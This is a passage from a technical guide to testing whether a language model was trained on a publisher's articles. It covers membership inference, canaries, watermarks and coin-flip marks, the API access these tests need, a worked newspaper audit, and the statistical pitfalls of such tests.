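4. How much text does she have? With one unmarked article, only a long verbatim copy is likely to convince anyone. Weaker evidence has to come from hundreds or thousands of texts.
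5. How often can she afford to be wrong? A 1% false positive rate may be enough for a private letter to Bob. She needs a lower one for a public accusation, or if she is screening many models.

The table groups the tests by the least access they need. "Guaranteed" means the false positive rate follows from a random choice, as long as the stated assumption holds. "Estimated" means the rate depends on comparison texts or a statistical model.

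| Least access | Test | Claim it supports | Main assumption | Text or queries | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's published text | Overlap with training batches | Text comes from a derivative of Alice's model | Alice shuffled her data and nobody reused the order | Several hundred thousand to millions of tokens | Guaranteed |
| | Retraining the end of the run | Same | Copies differ from the original only in order | Hundreds of tokens, many retrained copies | Estimated |
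| | Canaries in synthetic text | Bob trained on the canaries | Alice chose them at random | At least 90 planted and 90 unplanted | Guaranteed |
| Replies | Verbatim reproduction | Bob trained on the passage or a near copy | Other models would not write it | 50 tokens, up to thousands of requests | Estimated, often tiny |
| | Comparing continuations | Bob trained on the text | Comparison texts are exchangeable | 10 to 100 replies per text | Estimated |
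| | Word-by-word estimates | Same | Same | One request per token (PETAL) to 300 per word (WPMIA) | Estimated |
| | DE-COP quiz | Same | Same | 24 questions per passage | Estimated |
| | Radioactivity, TRACE | Bob trained on watermarked text | Random key, each phrase counted once | 5% to 100% of fine-tuning data | Guaranteed |
| | Word pairs | Bob trained on the marked dataset | Random pairs | 0.7% to 3.3% of fine-tuning tokens | Guaranteed |
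| | Invented facts | Bob trained on the facts | Random facts that nobody repeated | A few questions | Guaranteed |
| Replies and fine-tuning | CatShift | Bob trained on the corpus | Comparison corpus matches | Two rounds of replies | Estimated |
| Top 20 predictions | Secret prompt and reply | Bob trained on the planted texts | Random draw, known tokenizer | About 120,000 planted tokens | Guaranteed |
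| Probabilities for supplied text | Scores for one text | Bob trained on the text | Comparison texts are exchangeable | One text | Estimated |
| | Dataset inference | Bob trained on the corpus | Held-out text matches | Hundreds to thousands of texts per group | Estimated, unless the split was random |
| | Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | Same | The text-only classifier finds every difference in style | Often more than 2,000 texts | Estimated |
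| | CoDeC | Bob trained on this collection or a similar one | The usual cut-offs apply | One collection | Unknown |
| | Random strings, copyright traps | Bob trained on the marked documents | Random string | About 90 to 1,000 repetitions | Guaranteed |
| | STAMP | Bob trained on the published rephrasings | No key favours easier words | About 1,000 texts | Estimated |
| | Coin flip between two wordings | Bob trained on the published versions | Fair coin | About 1,300 texts if the model prefers 55% of them | Guaranteed |
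| | Order of a published file | Bob trained on the file in that order | Random order | Several copies in the training data | Guaranteed |
| | Order of a training run | Bob's model descends from Alice's | Alice shuffled her data and nobody reused the order | About 64 million tokens | Guaranteed |

### What commercial interfaces return in late 2026

The largest providers now return less than they did when researchers developed many of these tests. The log probability option in OpenAI's *Create chat completion* still covers only the tokens a model generates, and some OpenAI models lack even this. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, supports neither log probabilities nor a custom temperature. *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove both settings whenever a model reasons before it answers. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol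 and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which implies that the first three can still return log probabilities for their own output.

Google introduced a similar option in July 2025, which shows the probabilities of the chosen token and its top alternatives (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). Google has since withdrawn it from the Gemini 3 models, according to a reply to J_Kvt's post on its developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. A user reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests had worked until that day and then returned an error. Alice should send a test request to any newer Gemini model before she plans an audit around probabilities.

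Anthropic has a compatibility layer that lets programs written for OpenAI's interface call its Claude models. *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese version of the documentation, lists the log probability field as always empty. The English version, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, states that the layer silently ignores most unsupported settings, so Alice might request log probabilities and receive none, without an error message.

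None of these interfaces, as documented, gives Alice probabilities for her own text. She can therefore use the tests in the last group of the table only if Bob has published his weights, runs an interface that returns these probabilities, or agrees to give her access.

Tests that count replies have also become harder to interpret. Some recent Gemini models, including 3.6 Flash, ignore the temperature setting, according to Google's migration guide as cited in a post on Vincent Schmalbach's blog. A request that sets the temperature to 1 may therefore run at a different value. If a model reasons before answering, its next word also depends on reasoning that varies between requests. Anthropic's English page also mentions a text watermark. If the watermark favours certain words after a given context, as the green lists described earlier do, sending the same prompt 100 times would produce the same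 bias in every reply.

Some published experiments will soon be impossible to repeat through the same interface. From January 6, 2027, OpenAI will no longer let existing customers start new self-serve fine-tuning jobs, which CatShift requires. On January 14, it will shut down GPT-4o, the model in the study of O'Reilly's books. Alice should save every prompt and reply with its date and model version, because she may not be able to query the same model again.

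### An audit of 3,000 articles

Suppose Alice publishes a regional newspaper. She has 3,000 articles from before the cutoff date of Bob's chatbot and 500 from after it. The chatbot returns only replies, and she has never marked an article or held back a random selection. She can search for verbatim copies, compare continuations, estimate word probabilities or run the DE-COP quiz.

The verbatim search should come first because it needs no comparison articles. From each older article, she picks a 50-token passage in her reporters' own words, avoiding quotations and agency copy, and uses the 50 tokens before it as the prompt. She turns web search off and sends each prompt 20 times, which makes 60,000 requests in all. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol. If each request uses 100 input tokens and 60 output tokens, the total would be $48,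 plus the cost of any reasoning.

Alice makes only twenty attempts per passage, but the size of the archive improves her chance of finding a match. Suppose 100 of the 3,000 passages each have a probability of 0.001 of appearing in a given reply, and the rest never appear. Her chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or 86%. A model that had not trained on the passages would have about a 5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of producing even one of them if every token had two equally likely choices. The larger risk is that a passage also appears outside the archive.

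Suppose she finds four passages, each from a different article. She then searches the web and learns that one came from a council press release and that dozens of sites quote another. The remaining two are evidence that Bob trained on those passages or near copies of them. They don't show how he obtained the text or whether he used her other articles.

To test the archive as a whole, Alice has to compare the 3,000 older articles with the 500 newer ones. With 50 continuations per article, the N-Gram Coverage Attack would take 175,000 requests. Its AUC was only 0.53 to 0.54 on Pythia when dates mattered little. If it does equally well here, a t-test at the 1% level has a 45% to 73% chance of detecting training. But if a difference in style shifts the newer articles' scores by 0.1 standard deviations in the direction that makes Bob look guilty, she will accuse him about 40% of the time even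 if he is innocent.

She can look for such a difference by running the same comparison on open models whose published training data does not contain her articles. If those models show a similar gap, she should drop the accusation about the archive. If only Bob's model shows the gap, she has grounds to ask him where he got his data, but his model may have been trained on more text from other sources about the events in the older articles. The other two methods would not solve this problem, because they need comparison articles too.

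Documents may help her more than further queries would. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, note that the court in Bartz v. Anthropic relied on documents and the company's admissions and did not consider any technical analysis of the model's behaviour.

Alice can make future articles much easier to test. Before publishing each one, she writes two versions of a sentence, flips a coin to choose which to print, and deposits both versions and the result with a third party. She can later show Bob's chatbot the two versions in random order and ask which one the newspaper printed. A model independent of her coin flips would be right half the time, so her false positive rate is guaranteed. The earlier coin-flip test gives the same guarantee, but this one needs only the chatbot's replies.

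The test may still have little power. If training raises the share of correct answers to 55%, she needs 1,300 articles, which would take two and a half years to publish at ten a week. If training raises it only to 52%, she needs about 8,100. She should therefore also hide a random string in the code of every web page, with a different string for each site that carries her articles. She could test these strings if Bob published his weights or a court gave her access to token probabilities, and they might show which site he copied.

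### Fixing the rules in advance

Alice can invalidate a sound test by changing it after she sees the results. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* raised its threshold for Post-Hoc Dataset Inference from 0.05 to 0.1, partly because the p-values were high for texts that the models had trained on. The paper disclosed the change, and its purpose was to compare methods rather than accuse anyone. In an accusation, the same change would double the nominal false positive rate. Alice should write down her statistic, threshold, passages, prompts, number of requests and rules for excluding texts, and deposit this plan before she queries Bob's model.

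She also has to count every test she runs, including those she abandons. If she runs five valid, independent tests on each of four innocent models at the 1% level, she has an 18% chance of at least one false positive. Dividing the threshold by 20, the total number of tests, keeps this chance below 1%, but each test then needs a p-value of 0.0005 or less.

She should then run the whole procedure, including any judgements she makes by hand, on models known not to have been trained on her text. Ertan and colleagues did this by testing their base model before fine-tuning it. The AUCs were close to 0.5, as they should be, and a word-counting classifier that didn't use the model scored between 0.50 and 0.53. If Alice accuses Bob of copying her weights, a better control is a model trained separately on similar data, like the second Pythia model that Kuditipudi and colleagues used.

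Running the test on a few models that weren't trained on the text can expose a serious flaw, but it can't confirm a low false positive rate. If Alice tests ten such models and gets no false positives, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. She would need about 300 independent models with no false positives to lower this limit to 1%.

If her test does not reject the null hypothesis, she should report that too, along with the test's power. Suppose her comparison of continuations has a power of 60% and a false positive rate of 1%. A negative result multiplies the odds that Bob trained on her archive by 0.40/0.99, or about 0.4. If she put the probability at 50% before the test, she should now put it at about 29%, which does not rule out that he trained on it.

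### Bob's objections

Bob may argue that Alice's text was easy to predict. If she got the model to produce a long passage verbatim, she can send the same prompts to other capable models whose developers did not train on it. If those models don't produce the passage, his explanation is weaker. If she used coin flips, his argument fails, because the coin was equally likely to land on the less predictable version.

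Bob may say he trained on an aggregator's copy and never visited her website. This doesn't matter if she claimed only that his data contained her text or a near copy. If she claimed that he took it from her site, she needs a mark that appeared only there.

If Alice's test depends on held-out text, Bob will probably object that this text differs from the published text. Alice should already have checked for such differences with a text-only classifier and with models that weren't trained on the published text. If either can tell the two groups of text apart, she should withdraw the p-value.

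A harder objection is that her test makes far more mistakes on texts like hers than on the texts she used to measure its error rate. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) illustrates this with an imagined trial. An auditor gives the judge a list of images that a model supposedly trained on, with evidence that the test rarely flags images the model didn't train on. The model's owner then finds similar images that were definitely not in the training data and asks the judge to run the test on those.

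Rezaei and Liu tried this with five membership tests on small image classifiers, taking the look-alikes from separate public images. The false positive rate on look-alikes was between 1.3 and 1,842 times the auditor's rate. The lowest ratio came from a test that already flagged 68% of ordinary non-members, and the highest from one whose rate rose from 0.003% to between 5% and 6%. For LiRA on one of the classifiers, the rate rose about a hundredfold, from 0.011% to about 1.1%.

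Forensic scientists have had similar problems. Rezaei and Liu cite firearm studies in which examiners matched ammunition to a gun. The false positive rate was 0.02% when the right gun was always among the candidates and 1.5% in a study where it might not be. DNA analysts calculate the chance of a random match using a formula that accounts for differences between ethnic groups.

The objection also applies to language models, although the exact multiples may not, because these classifiers had trained on the same images many times. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment with arXiv papers, training on other papers from the same source raised a paper's log-likelihood more than training on the paper itself did. Alice should therefore report her error rate both on all the comparison articles and on those most similar to the ones she flagged. If she published one of 1,000 versions, chosen at random,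 the other 999 are look-alikes, and the rank bound accounts for them. Rezaei and Liu would still allow the weaker tests in an investigation, where a positive result can justify looking for other evidence.

Bob may also have reworded her articles before training on them. Ertan and colleagues study such a dispute, in which a prosecutor can query the model but the judge cannot see the training data. They fine-tuned models on reworded documents and ran eight membership tests using the originals. Across five kinds of text, the average AUC fell from 0.66–0.69 to 0.56–0.60, although the models remained about as good at answering questions about the content. This fine-tuning trained only a small set of added weights. When the researchers updated all the weights, AUCs were still 0.7 to 0.8 after rewording. They conclude that membership tests alone cannot settle a copyright dispute.

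These experiments give more reason to doubt a negative result than a positive one. Rewording a text makes training on it harder to detect, but it does not cause a valid test to give a positive result for a model that never trained on the text. A negative result is also correct if Alice claimed that Bob trained on near-verbatim copies and he used only paraphrases.

She can recover some of the lost power by pooling articles. If the AUC falls from 0.68 to 0.58, the number of texts she needs rises from about 60 to about 320 per group, by the sample-size formula for dataset inference. Rewording would also destroy most marks in her articles, but Bob would have to reword everything he collects unless he knows which articles carry them.
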